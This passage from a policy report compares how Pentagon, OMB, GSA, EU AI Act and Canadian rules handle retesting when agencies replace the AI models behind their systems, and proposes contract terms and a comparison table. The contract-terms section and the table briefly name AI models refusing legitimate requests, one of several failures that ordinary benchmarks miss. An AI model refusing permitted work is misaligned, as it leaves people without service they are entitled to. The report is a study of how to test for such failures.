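An older Pentagon rule, Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, is much stricter about retesting. Vought cites it as one of the policies that apply in place of the civilian rules. The 2023 version requires regression tests after changes to a weapon's software, to check that critical safety features still work. This comes closer than any of the civilian rules to requiring a comparison with the old version. But the directive covers weapon systems, and Maven probably falls outside it because it proposes targets for people to approve, even though a mistake there could also kill someone.

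Hegseth's 30-day deadline for the Pentagon runs from a new model's public release to its first use, while GSA's 30 days are an overlap when both models are available before the old one is withdrawn. An office could meet both by giving the new model to a few users within a month, testing it on real work, and retiring the old one only once it has the results. The two conflict only if deploying a new model means retiring the old one the same day.

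Testing has also not been the main cause of delay. GPT-5.6 took two months to reach Microsoft's government cloud. ChatGPT and Grok joined GenAI.mil more than eight months after the platform opened. An agency's staff can grade 1,000 answers while engineers and security officials do their own work, if the agency can use the model elsewhere, such as through a vendor's commercial service with unclassified questions. They would then need to repeat a smaller set of the questions on the classified network, where the model may have different filters and no web search.

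The one-month deadline conflicts with thorough testing of agents. Ruling out rare failures takes thousands of realistic and varied trials, and few offices could run that many in a month, particularly for several vendors at once. An office could still meet the deadline by giving the agent read-only access to files until the test results are available.

Using speed as a criterion for choosing vendors creates a second risk. A vendor that holds back the government version of a model for extra testing could lose business to one that doesn't. A vendor can still delay the public release to fix a fault without missing the deadline, because the days are counted from that release. The Pentagon could avoid this risk by counting the days from when a model passes a basic set of tests, provided it also set a deadline for the tests.

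### Retesting in the European Union and Canada

The EU's AI Act is more explicit about changes. A provider must complete a conformity assessment before selling a high-risk AI system or putting it into service. This is a check against the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, documentation and human oversight. The system needs a new assessment after any "substantial modification". A change counts as substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

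High-risk uses include deciding who gets public benefits and assessing asylum claims. If a benefits agency replaced Claude with GPT in such a system, the change would often count as a substantial modification, because the new model could change how accurate the decisions are. The organisation that makes a substantial modification can become legally responsible as the provider, so an agency whose own engineers made the switch might have to do the assessment itself.

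The definition leaves some room to avoid this. A provider could describe future model upgrades in its first assessment, along with the tests each one must pass, and then argue that they were planned. That would be reasonable if the tests were good, because it would make retesting routine, but weak tests would make it a loophole. Providers carry out most of these assessments themselves, so the EU also has the problem of vendors grading their own work.

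The EU has postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and asylum, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, much as OMB's memoranda do.

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, already in force, applies to federal systems that make or support administrative decisions about people. A department must complete an algorithmic impact assessment before it launches such a system, publish the results, and update the assessment when the system's functionality or scope changes. Replacing the model may not count as such a change, because a department could argue that an application that sorts the same visa files in the same way has the same functionality, whichever model it runs on. But because the assessments are public, outsiders can at least check whether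 the department updated one after changing the model.

### Terms an agency can add

GSA's March draft would let an agency and a contractor agree on extra terms for a particular order, including terms on changes of model, so the agency would not have to wait for better rules. A benefits office could require its supplier to run 500 of the office's questions on both models before a switch and hand over all the answers. The contract could let the office postpone the switch if more than 25 of the new model's answers were clearly worse. It could also require separate results for questions with false premises, refusals of legitimate requests, and errors in answers marked as confident. The supplier would probably charge for this testing, and the contract would need exceptions for security emergencies and for model retirements the supplier does not control.

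Such terms are necessary because the general rules hardly touch the three behaviours that most often escape ordinary benchmarks.

| Rule | False premises | Refusals | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMB M-25-21 (high-impact civilian uses) | Tested only if the agency chooses to | Tested only if the agency chooses to | Tested only if the agency chooses to |
| OMB M-26-04 | Optional scores on ambiguous questions | Usage policy required, details of filters optional | Models must acknowledge uncertainty, with no measure set |
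| GSA clause, since October 2026 | Reasonable efforts at factual answers, and notice if truthfulness falls | Notice if guardrails weaken, but over-refusal not named | Duty to acknowledge uncertainty, with no measure set |
| Pentagon strategy, January 2026 | No specific test | Contracts to allow any lawful use, with no test of the model | No specific test |
| Presidential memorandum, June 2026 | General call for reliable AI | General call for controllable AI | General call for reliable AI |
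| EU AI Act (high-risk uses, from December 2027) | Suitable accuracy overall | No specific test | Design must help users guard against automation bias |
| Canada's directive | No specific test | No specific test | No specific test |
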